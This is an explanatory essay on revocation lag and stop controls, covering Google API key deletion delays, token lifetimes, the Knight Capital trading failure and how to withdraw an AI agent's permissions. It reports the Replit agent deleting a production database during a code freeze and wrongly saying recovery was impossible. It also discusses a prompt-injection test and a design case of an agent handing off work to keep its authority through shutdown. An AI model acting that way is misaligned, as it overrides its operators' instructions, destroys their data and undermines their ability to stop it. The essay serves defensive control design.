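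The delay was the same whether a key gave access to Google's Gemini AI models, its maps or its BigQuery database, but it varied with the type of credential. Newer Gemini keys stopped working about a minute after deletion, and keys for service accounts, which belong to programs, stopped after about five seconds.

Leon reports no case in which anyone exploited the delay. The main danger is an outside attacker who already has a leaked key. If the project uses Gemini, that key may give access to uploaded files and stored conversations, and 16 minutes is long enough for a program to make thousands of requests. The delay also weakens the common precaution of creating a key for one task and deleting it when the task ends. Google's older keys would keep working for 8 minutes or more after that.

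### Google's response

Google's console hid a deleted key and displayed the message, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." Users had no way to speed up the deletion or confirm that it had finished. They could watch a graph of requests for signs of continued use, but Google grouped refused requests from all deleted keys under a single "unknown" label. An investigator therefore could not tell whether those requests came from a thief or from a forgotten program that still had an old key.

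Google was more open about delays in restoring keys than about delays in deleting them. An owner can restore a deleted key within 30 days, and Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* warns that the restoration may take a few minutes to propagate.

Aikido reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix". According to Leon, Google considers propagation delay a known property of the system, not a security issue. Google does not appear to have announced a change since.

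Google's design is defensible because, as with Zanzibar, local copies let servers respond quickly and keep working when they lose contact with the rest of the system.

The purpose of the keys may also explain the delay. Google Cloud describes standard API keys as a way to link requests to a project for billing and usage limits. They do not identify who is making the request. A few minutes of misattributed map requests cost little, so there may have been no need for faster deletion when the keys did only that, but the same delay is harder to accept when a key gives access to private files.

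Scale alone can't explain the 23-minute delay, because Google's other credentials also operate at Google's scale and stop working much sooner after deletion. Replacing an old system that many customers rely on could still take a lot of work. Correcting the message in the console would be easy, and owners would at least know to keep watching for use of the deleted key.

### Amazon's delays

For comparison, Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted access key at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, kept working for about four seconds. Amazon acknowledges similar delays in other parts of its cloud. According to its documentation, changes in its key-management service, which looks after encryption keys, usually spread within a few seconds but can take several minutes.

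| Change | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Tests by Leon |
| Delete a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Tests by Leon |
| Delete a Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | Tests by Leon |
| Delete an AWS access key | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae, cited by Leon |
| Change in Amazon's key-management service | Usually under a few seconds, sometimes several minutes | Amazon's documentation |

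Amazon advises programmers to have their software wait briefly and retry if a request fails because a change has not yet taken effect. For one kind of permission, called a grant, it also offers a token that lets the holder use the new permission immediately. These measures only help users who are waiting for access to begin. An owner who is removing access should plan for the delay of several minutes that Amazon mentions, even if most changes take seconds.

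### Tokens that carry their own proof

An API key contains no information about what its holder may do, so a server has to look the key up in a list. The revocation lag comes from stale copies of that list. Many access tokens avoid this lookup. The token itself contains the names of the issuer, the user or program it stands for, and the service it is meant for, as well as when it becomes valid and when it expires. The issuer adds a digital signature, a code that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check. If someone alters the token, the signature no longer matches.

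A service that receives such a token checks the signature and expiry time and, if both are valid, grants access without contacting the issuer. The service therefore can't tell whether the issuer has since cancelled the token. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research services that share logins, treats such tokens as impossible to revoke in practice.

If a token lasts for a time L and the issuer withdraws it at a time t after issuing it, the revocation lag is

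L − t

A one-hour token issued at 12:00 and withdrawn at 12:20 still works until 13:00, so the lag is 40 minutes. Propagating the withdrawal faster doesn't shorten the lag, because the service never checks whether a token has been withdrawn.

Even a fast key deletion may not end access, also because programs commonly exchange a service-account key for short-lived, self-contained access tokens. Google may reject the deleted key after five seconds but still accept a token that a program obtained a minute earlier.

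The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed this trade-off in a public draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). A central server that tracks every session can end one whenever necessary, but it reputedly copes badly with large, distributed systems and seldom works across organisations. Self-contained tokens handle heavy traffic and work across organisations, but they are less secure. A single login can also produce many access tokens for different services, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that cutting them all off is "extremely complicated if not technically impossible".

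### Shorter lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. NIST (2026) published its final, voluntary guidance on 15 September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that the guidance limits access and identity tokens to one hour and requires services to reject expired ones. It followed two major attacks in which intruders forged tokens, one of which led to the theft of more than 60,000 emails from a single government agency. The attacks were caused by stolen signing keys and, in the email theft, faulty checks, rather than by revocation lag, but a short lifetime also limits how long a stolen token is useful.

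Token lifetimes of one hour are already common. AARC recommends one hour as the default for tokens that services check without contacting the issuer, with a minimum of 15 minutes. Microsoft's default is a random value between 60 and 90 minutes, according to Identity Authority's *Token Lifetime*. The randomness probably keeps many tokens from needing renewal at once, as happened with the leases after the DynamoDB failure.

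Users usually also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer than the access token, so they do not have to log in again every hour. When the access token expires, the user's program sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token. After a revocation, the issuer refuses this exchange.

Access tokens, like Gray and Cheriton's leases, can have fairly short terms and still avoid most checks with the server that issues them. An agent that makes one request a second makes 3,600 requests on an hour-long token and 300 on a five-minute token, but the shorter token cuts the longest possible delay before a revocation takes effect from 60 minutes to 5. ArdurAI's *revocation v0.1*, a small project's specification for delegated authority, recommends five minutes for one of its credentials and an hour for another.

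Tokens with shorter lifetimes make their holders more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer is down for ten minutes and renewals are evenly spread, about a sixth of the holders of hour-long tokens lose access, compared with all holders of five-minute tokens. Stopping is usually the right default for an agent that can't renew its token, but a hospital might reasonably choose to maintain access for the system its doctors use to read patient records.

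### Asking the issuer, or waiting to hear from it

A service can also ask the issuer about a token each time someone presents it, which is called introspection. Identity Authority's *Token Revocation* notes that a signed token may otherwise remain technically valid until it expires, even after the issuer has revoked it. But with introspection, every request has to wait for the issuer's answer, and the service can't safely grant access when the issuer is unreachable. Self-contained tokens were meant to avoid both problems. A service that caches each answer for 30 seconds reduces the traffic but may accept a revoked token for up to another 30 seconds.

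As with Zanzibar's permission checks, the overhead of fresh checks matters less if services make them only before important actions. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft suggests single-use or very short-lived access tokens for high-risk applications, which also require the issuer to decide again whether to grant access.

In event-based revocation, when an administrator disables an account, the issuer sends a message to each participating service, which then refuses the account's tokens even if they have not expired. Microsoft's version is called Continuous Access Evaluation. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, developed the Shared Signals Framework so that companies can exchange these messages in a common format.

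If a message takes a time E to reach a service and take effect, the lag becomes

the smaller of E and L − t

Suppose an administrator revokes a 24-hour token one hour after it was issued. If the revocation message takes effect in 30 seconds, the token stops working then, but if the message is lost, the token works for another 23 hours. Microsoft's long-lived tokens last about 20 to 28 hours, according to Identity Authority, so a lost message could leave one usable for many hours. ArdurAI therefore requires short token lifetimes even where services receive revocation messages.

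IDPro, an association of identity professionals, considers real-time revocation ideal and token lifetimes especially important for organisations that lack it. That seems right, but organisations with real-time revocation also need token lifetimes short enough to be acceptable if revocation messages fail.

Broader revocation tools are still in development. The NIST draft asked issuers to consider two proposed internet standards, one for publishing the status of tokens so services can look it up, and one for revoking access across many systems at once.

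### Limiting what a revoked credential can do

Mascellino reports that NIST's guidance applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use, but leaves the wider risks of agent access to guidelines still in preparation. In a post about agents, NIST criticises API keys and other fixed credentials for giving overly broad access, and recommends tokens restricted to particular tasks and services. Narrower permissions reduce the damage possible during the lag, though they do not shorten it. A leftover token that can only read one folder is much less dangerous than one that can delete the company's database.

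Another protection ties a token to the program that received it. The program must prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This does little when a company wants to stop its own agent, because the agent was given the token legitimately and has the key.

### Confirming that access has ended

Owners often have only the console's confirmation that a revocation worked. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, an article in a commercial security newsletter, recommends measuring the time from the revocation command to the final denied access at the last important system. Disabling an account at the login service may leave an application's own session running, and an application may still trust a withdrawn signing key because it has kept a copy. Aikido stops measuring at the last request that succeeds, which is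 slightly better. In the Google trials, a refusal often came before another success, so the first refusal would have wrongly suggested that access had ended.

Published targets could make such measurements more common. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". The words "or dying" could allow a delay like Google's, so a useful standard would also need a deadline after which every request using the credential fails.

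The wait for someone to revoke a key can be far longer than any of these delays. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public code collections on GitHub. In July 2026, the company found 543,699 exposed credentials that still worked, half of which had been public for at least 784 days. The sample leaves out credentials that their owners had already revoked, so 784 days is not a typical response time. Propagation delay matters most to owners who respond quickly, such as a company that notices an agent misbehaving and deletes its key within a minute.

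## Automated trading: checks before the order and alerts after it

Software that trades shares can do serious damage in less than a minute. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes. It cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Senior staff noticed something odd as soon as the market opened, but Knight had no automatic link between the screen they were watching and the software sending the orders.

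### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was filled.

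In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for 212 parent orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that those parent orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. The eighth server therefore had an out-of-date program and the router had out-of-date information about which orders still needed filling, both by accident.

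The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, averaging about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other investors got better or worse prices as a result. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

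After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

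Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### The missing check

Knight did check orders for errors, but mostly before they reached the router, and here the router itself was creating the errors. The SEC pointed to the lack of a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a parent order of Q shares, such a control could allow a new child order only if

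shares traded + shares in outstanding orders + shares in the new order ≤ Q

Like the budget reservations for purchasing agents, this rule can be applied without knowing why the router is sending an order. Knight's only price limit on the router's orders did not apply to the 212 parent orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also lacked an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. If the final position of about $6.65 billion had built up at a steady pace, it would have passed that limit within the first second.

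Knight had received a different kind of warning the previous October. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, one of its trading desks kept using the test data on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC noted that Knight had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

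### What US law requires before an order leaves

The law already required the checks that Knight lacked. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds", both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Brokers must also block orders that appear erroneous, such as duplicates or orders with an unreasonable price or size. Surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade.

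In the release adopting the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explained why later detection was not enough. If faulty software sends r orders a second, each worth v, and t seconds pass before anyone stops it, the value of the mistaken orders is

r × t × v

The SEC gave the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. During a two-minute delay, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

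Before the SEC's rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, partly because this was faster. The rule ended that practice and so applied complete mediation to share trading. The SEC required a blocking check even though some of these customers measure delays in millionths of a second.

The Knight case shows that a legal duty does not guarantee a working control. Knight's compliance reviews largely listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm paid 12 million dollars to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

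In June 2026 the SEC proposed an amendment to the rule. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a conforming change that follows from a plan to abolish a separate rule about trading at inferior prices. The amendment should therefore leave the main checks in place.

### The EU's five-second alert

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm are more specific about timing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out controls that act at different moments:

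| Control | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Blocks or cancels orders outside the limits | On order entry |
| Limit on repeated executions | Disables the trading system until a designated person re-enables it | After a set number of repeats |
| "Kill functionality" | Lets the firm cancel any or all unexecuted orders on every market | Immediately, in an emergency |
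| Real-time alerts | Warn staff of unexpected or disorderly trading | Within five seconds of the event |
| Market-manipulation alerts | Flag suspicious patterns for investigation | By the start of the next trading day, or its end if people do part of the work |

The limit on repeated executions closely fits Knight's failure because it requires only counting executions. Firms must also include every order in their calculations as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders, so even a limit connected to the router would have lagged behind the purchases the firm was already committed to.

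A related EU regulation for trading venues explains the five-second figure. It treats an alert as useful only if it arrives almost immediately, and sets five seconds as the longest acceptable delay. At Knight's average pace, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in five seconds, compared with 4 million in total.

But the five-second limit applies only to the alert. Someone then has to understand it and act, and the regulation asks for this "as soon as possible" without giving a number. If a is the delay before the alert, h the time a person takes to respond and s the time the stop takes to work, the number of orders sent is

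r × (a + h + s)

At the SEC's figure of 1,000 orders a second, 125,000 orders go through if an alert takes five seconds to arrive and a person takes two minutes to respond, even if the stop itself is instant. Only 5,000 of those orders are due to the delay in the alert.

Several of the European Commission's other requirements should help firms respond faster. Monitoring staff must be reachable in an emergency, and firms must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, something Knight's staff could not quickly work out. Firms must also test their systems and controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, a test Knight's monitoring tool might well have failed.

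The kill functionality cannot reverse a completed trade. At Knight, it would have cancelled any orders still waiting on the exchanges, but the router would have kept sending new ones until someone shut it down. A separate provision of the regulation requires firms to be able to shut down such systems without disrupting the market.

### What to block and what to watch

Both sets of rules put a blocking check where software can judge an order from simple facts, such as its price, its size or the running total, and where waiting would be dangerous. The SEC's formula shows when waiting is too dangerous. If a firm can tolerate at most D dollars of mistaken orders, everything from the first bad order to the effective stop must fit into

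t ≤ D / (r × v)

In the SEC's example, a broker willing to risk 6 million dollars would have one second to stop trading. An alert that arrived after five seconds would be too late even if someone responded instantly, so only an automatic limit could protect that broker. If a single action could do more damage than an agent's operator is willing to risk, stopping the agent after that action would also be too late.

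Market manipulation is harder to block because it depends on context. A trader might place large orders and cancel them to give others a false idea of demand. Each order could look normal, and honest traders cancel orders too. Software would have to examine the whole pattern, and blocking orders on suspicion would stop a lot of legitimate trading. The EU regulation therefore allows alerts to arrive the next day, and says firms should tune their surveillance to reduce both false alarms and missed cases. A firm can still report the trader after an alert, though other investors may already have lost money.

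Blocking checks also stop some legitimate orders, so the regulation lets a firm submit an order that its limits have blocked. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade, the risk department must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it. This is a sensible model for agents. An agent that needs to make an unusually large payment can request approval for that payment alone, so the company does not have to raise the limit for all the others.

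### Stop duties in AI law

Laws on AI contain much less about speed. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding stop requirement. Only three of these apply to a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Perez counted enacted laws, including several that had not yet taken effect.

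None of the stop duties Perez describes specifies how many seconds or minutes a running system has to halt. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state, but it does not define a safe state or set a deadline for reaching one. South Korea's law lets government agencies request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and Vietnam's requires developers and providers to suspend or recall a system when that is needed to deal with a serious incident.

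The existing deadlines are much longer and concern other things. California gives an AI provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's required labelling. EU authorities can give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. The AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are measured in days. A vetoed California bill would have required the ability to "promptly" shut a model down, but set no time limit.

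The closest match to the trading rules is a company policy, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022. It requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, including how long each would take to reach every endpoint, but it sets no maximum time.

A single legal limit for all AI systems would probably be a mistake. Perez points out that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the very release the stop was meant to prevent. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's files could also leave a mess. It would make more sense for laws to require companies to measure how long a stop takes and to limit what an agent can do in that time.

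A rule that sets a deadline would also have to specify what must stop. The EU trading rule covers a firm's unexecuted orders on every market the firm uses. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, including the model, the agent's connections to tools and the servers that run it. Perez found no law that provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once. If a company stops only the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. A separate problem is whether stop functions in agent software do what their names suggest.

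### Orders are easier to count than agents' actions

Trading controls work well partly because orders are uniform. Every order has a quantity and can be compared with a market price, so software can add up thousands of them and detect when something is wrong. An agent's actions have no common unit, so a limit of 20 deletions a day treats 20 scrap files and 20 customer databases alike. An email also has no market price from which to calculate a sensible range.

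The comparison is closest for actions that resemble orders, such as payments, purchases and renting computers. For these, companies can copy the trading rules almost directly, with a limit on each action, a limit on the total and an automatic halt after too many repeats. Repeat limits are also useful for other kinds of actions, because an agent stuck in a loop may do damage even when each action is harmless on its own.

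Knight could sell its unwanted shares, although at a heavy loss, but nobody can take back a confidential document that an agent has emailed to a stranger. That risk calls for a blocking check before the email is sent. However, whether an email is harmful depends on context, and in trading, such judgments are usually left to a later review. Later review works better on human traders because they can lose their jobs and licences, and it is unclear whether anything similar would restrain an agent. It may be better to hold each email that leaves the company until a person or another program has reviewed it. This makes the review a blocking check, so the agent has to wait.

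## Withdrawing an AI agent's permissions while it is working

When an alert or a review shows that an agent is misbehaving, its owner will usually want to withdraw its permissions at once. The agent may still be able to act until the withdrawal takes effect. If it takes v actions a second and the withdrawal takes w seconds to work, the number of further actions it can take is

v × w

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) applies the SEC's formula for mistaken orders to permissions, leaving out the price and multiplying the request rate by the length of the window. In a 60-second window, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while a program making 100 a second can make 6,000. With the 16-minute median lag of Google's older API keys, the same program could make 96,000.

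Parakhin argues that login systems built for people tolerate delays that are dangerous at the speed AI agents work, and proposes limiting permissions by the number of actions instead of by time. Parakhin is a data engineer at Okta, which sells login and permission software and stands to gain if customers worry about revocation. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the simulation code is public.

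A single agent built on a language model usually takes far fewer than 100 actions a second, because the model has to reason between actions. An agent that acts once every three seconds would take 20 actions in a minute, fewer than the person. Rates like 100 a second arise when an agent starts a program that sends requests by itself, or when many agents work in parallel. Parakhin's remedy works much better for the single program than for the many agents.

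### Four ways to end a permission

Parakhin borrows the analysis from computer processors. Each processor core keeps its own copy of data from main memory, and when one core changes the data, the others must stop using their old copies. An access token is likewise a stored copy of a decision that the issuer may have changed since.

Parakhin simulated four strategies for ending a permission. In the main scenario, a single agent updates sales records at 100 actions per tick. A tick is a step of simulated time with no fixed length. The issuer withdraws the permission at the start. In the table, d is the network delay, c the interval between checks, L the lifetime of the permission and n the number of actions it covers.

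| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Most actions after withdrawal | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | The issuer notifies every holder | v × d | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Check on use | The agent asks the issuer at intervals | v × (d + c) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Expire by time | The permission runs out | v × L | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Expire after n actions | The agent uses up its allowance and the issuer refuses a new one | n | 50 |

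Only the last limit does not depend on the agent's speed. If the agent has used k of its n actions when the issuer withdraws the permission, it can take n − k more before it must ask for a renewal, which the issuer refuses. A faster agent takes those actions sooner but cannot take more of them.

### How much the simulation adds

The four results were identical in all ten runs and matched the formulas exactly. This was almost certain to happen, because a program that sends 100 actions per tick for 60 ticks sends 6,000 actions. The simulation confirms that Parakhin's code follows the definitions, but it can't show how a real login system would behave because it doesn't include one.

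Parakhin's central result is that the action limit cuts unauthorised actions by a factor of 120 compared with expiry by time. This factor, 6,000 divided by 50, results from choosing a lifetime of 60 ticks and an allowance of 50 actions. With 5 ticks and 500 actions, the two strategies would have tied.

The comparison also understates how well checking on use can work. Despite the strategy's name, the simulated agent checks only every 23 ticks. It does have one advantage, a network delay of one tick against five for the push strategy. With a delay of five, the result would have been 2,800 instead of 2,400. But Parakhin did not simulate the most obvious strategy, which is to check before every action. In that case c would be zero, and Parakhin's own formula would give 100. A blocking check could lower the figure further, because the agent would have to wait for each answer.

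The action limit did not perform best in two other scenarios. The first had ten payment agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. Pushing the withdrawal allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised actions, compared with 29.9 for expiry by time, 32.3 for an action limit of 60, and 35.3 for checking at intervals. Expiry did well partly because the permissions had only 20 ticks left when the issuer withdrew them.

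In the other scenario, a sudden burst of activity triggered an automatic withdrawal. Checking at intervals did best, allowing 10.8 actions, compared with 16 for the action limit and about 2,951 for expiry by time. No permissions could expire during the simulation because they lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300. Parakhin acknowledges that the ranking changes between scenarios and presents the action limit as a reliable backstop, which seems fair.

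An action limit has a weakness of its own, which is that it sets no limit on time. An agent that acts once an hour could keep using a withdrawn permission with 50 actions left for two days. It is safer to give each permission both limits, so that the number of actions after a withdrawal is at most

the smaller of n and v × L

### What renewal costs

An agent has to contact the issuer each time it uses up its allowance. Parakhin estimates the overhead by dividing the renewal time by the number of actions in the allowance. If a renewal takes one tick, the overhead is 2 percent for an allowance of 50 and 10 percent for an allowance of 10.

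That estimate is about right for an agent that takes one action per tick. But the simulated sales agent takes 100, so it would use up an allowance of 50 actions in half a tick and then wait a whole tick for the next one, spending two-thirds of its time waiting. It could request the next allowance before the current one runs out, but it might then hold most of two allowances when its permissions are withdrawn, and the limit would be closer to 100 actions than 50. Low limits suit agents that reason for seconds between actions, because the waits would barely slow them down.

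The services that receive an agent's requests should count how many times it uses a permission, because a compromised agent could ignore its own counter. If several servers accept the same permission, they need either a shared record of its uses or a reserved share of the allowed uses for each server, as they do for a spending limit.

### Many agents, and actions of unequal harm

Parakhin's limit applies to each permission separately. If m agents each hold a permission for n actions, they can take up to

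m × n

actions between them after a withdrawal. Suppose the 100 actions a second come from 100 agents that each act once a second. Over 60 seconds, expiry by time would allow 6,000 actions. An allowance of 50 actions per agent would allow 5,000, which is hardly an improvement.

Agents that copy themselves raise the total further if each copy inherits the full allowance, much as the two purchasing agents could each buy an item. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes dividing what remains of the original allowance among the copies and retiring the original agent in the same step. A copy that is offline when its ancestor loses its permissions may later present a saved grant that still looks valid. Zhu and Wang therefore require services to check the record of withdrawals for an agent and all its ancestors whenever the agent tries to act.

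An allowance of 50 actions, like a daily limit on deletions, does not account for how much harm each action does. Parakhin calls this an open problem, since a compromised agent could use the rest of its allowance on the most damaging actions.

A partial answer is to limit each permission according to the kind of action it allows. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a permission to send money covers one transfer and expires after 30 seconds. A gateway between the agent and its tools also checks at every call whether anyone has withdrawn the permission. If the agent has passed work to another agent, the gateway checks every link in the chain of delegation each time, even if it found the chain valid before.

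The gateway's basic check took a median of about 80 microseconds. At 100 actions a second, checking every action would add less than 1 percent to the running time, so it is hard to argue that the checks are too slow. The 80 microseconds do not include the time a withdrawal might need to reach the gateway from another machine.

Low limits also don't separate harmful actions from legitimate ones. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran a small test in which malicious text was meant to steer an agent into making three harmful calls. A simple version of the system, with only time and count limits, allowed eight calls before the allowance ran out. The full version also checked each call's purpose and the source of sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient. It blocked all three harmful calls, and the agent still finished the task.

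### Whether the Replit deletion was a revocation failure

Parakhin cites one real event, a coding agent's deletion of a company's database in July 2025, as "a concrete instance of this failure class". Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent from Replit, whose service builds software from users' plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze".

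The code freeze was an instruction, which the Replit agent disobeyed. Neither Fortune nor The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that anyone had withdrawn the agent's access to the database. Lemkin complained that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products, and The Register reports that the agent broke another freeze seconds later. Nobody has shown that the agent exploited a delay. It still had valid permission when it deleted the data, so there was no revocation lag to shorten.

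An allowance of 50 actions might not have helped, because deleting a database can take a single command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the one customers rely on, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases takes away a permission the agent should not have had. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said this was impossible.

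Parakhin's argument does not depend on the Replit incident, which is a poor example of slow revocation because faster revocation would not have fixed the actual fault.

### Work the agent has already handed on

All four of Parakhin's strategies assume that the danger ends when the agent loses its permission. But by then the agent may have handed work to another party. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what it takes to establish that an agent's authority is really gone.

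A hotel booking shows how an agent's action can take effect after its permissions are withdrawn. Suppose an agent is arranging a conference for a company's sales department. It asks a hotel to hold a room, then queues a message telling a booking program to confirm the reservation. The sales department then calls off the conference. The person shutting the agent down learns that the task service has accepted the cancellation of the agent's task, the issuer has revoked its token, and its process has ended. All of this is true, but the message is still in the queue. The booking program later picks it up and confirms the room, and the company has to pay.

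Each of the three facts covers only part of the system:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task service accepted the cancellation | The service received the request and may be trying to stop | Subtasks and prepared actions may go ahead |
| The issuer revoked the token | Services that check with the issuer will refuse that token | Other tokens derived from it may work, and services may finish requests they have already accepted |
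| The agent's process ended | One program on one machine has stopped | Queues, scheduled jobs and remote programs may carry on |

Combining the three does not help, because none of them covers the queue. Shutting down the booking program would stop the room from being booked, but it would also interrupt legitimate work if the research department were using the program under its own valid authorisation. Leaving the program untouched would let it keep acting on the sales department's cancelled authorisation.

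This can go wrong without anyone having bad intentions, since the booking program is only carrying out an old message. Zhu and Wang also design for an agent that deliberately tries to keep its authority, for example by handing out work just before it is shut down. They report no real case of either kind.

### A barrier at the service that accepts the action

Zhu and Wang's solution is to place the final refusal at the service where the action would take effect, which in the example is the hotel's reservation system. The shutdown has four steps:

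1. A central record marks the current version of the sales department's authorisation as retired. Nobody can use that version to issue new permissions or to widen old ones.
2. Every service that could act on the authorisation adds a barrier to its own log. It refuses any later action that depends on the retired version.
3. Each service reports the actions it accepted before the barrier and any related work it still holds.
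4. A separate checker compares the reports and decides whether anything remains.

Between the first two steps, the hotel might still accept the booking, because the central record has changed but the hotel's own barrier is not yet in place. Zhu and Wang leave this gap open but require the hotel to issue a receipt for every such booking, so that the company knows what got through. The services don't need synchronized clocks, because each only has to check whether an action came before or after the barrier in its own log.

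Messages between services need a separate check because checking each service can miss a message in transit. The queue can correctly report that it is empty just after sending a message, and the booking program can report that it has no work just before receiving it. Each message therefore carries a unique number, and the checker looks for exactly one outcome for each: the receiver accepted it, refused it, or let it expire under an enforced deadline.

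The research department's bookings can continue only after the booking program explicitly moves them to that department's own current authorisation. A booking that needed both departments' approval has to stop, because one of those approvals no longer exists.

All of this depends on services following the rules. *Access Control for Agentic AI* points out that a compromised service can ignore a revocation, and Zhu and Wang exclude that case from their guarantee.

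### Stopped, not stopped or unknown

The checker gives one of three verdicts. In plain words, they are:

- **Stopped.** Every listed service has its barrier in place, and the reports account for every earlier action and every message.
- **Not stopped.** The evidence shows something specific that is still live, such as a message nobody has dealt with.
- **Unknown.** Nothing live has turned up, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

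If the checker finds work still running, it reports "not stopped", even when other evidence is missing. It never changes "unknown" to "stopped" just because time has passed, since an action such as a payment that got no reply may still go through.

"Stopped" also means only that one authorisation can no longer cause a new action at the listed services. Programs may still be running, and the agent's earlier actions may not have been reversed. If the hotel accepted the booking before its barrier, the company has a receipt for it and still has to cancel the room.

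### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases, and every result matched what they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, which all used the same action, a worker program scheduled the action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway.

With cancellation alone, the service accepted the late action in both cases. When the central record had also retired the authorisation but the service had no barrier, the service still accepted the action in the one case tested. With the barrier in place, it refused the action in both cases and in two further ones, one where the system restarted and one where a program had loaded its information before the shutdown.

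In other tests of the verdicts, two cases with missing information produced "unknown", and two with unfinished work or an undelivered message produced "not stopped". A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to break the rules while keeping the records' digital fingerprints consistent.

The tests show that the barrier, rather than the cancellation or the central record, stops the late action. The sample is small, but the tests follow a fixed order of events, so repeating them would add little. The more important limit is that everything ran locally, with a stand-in for the service and no hotel, bank or cloud company involved. The tests therefore do not show how long a shutdown would take across real companies, or how often it would end in "unknown".

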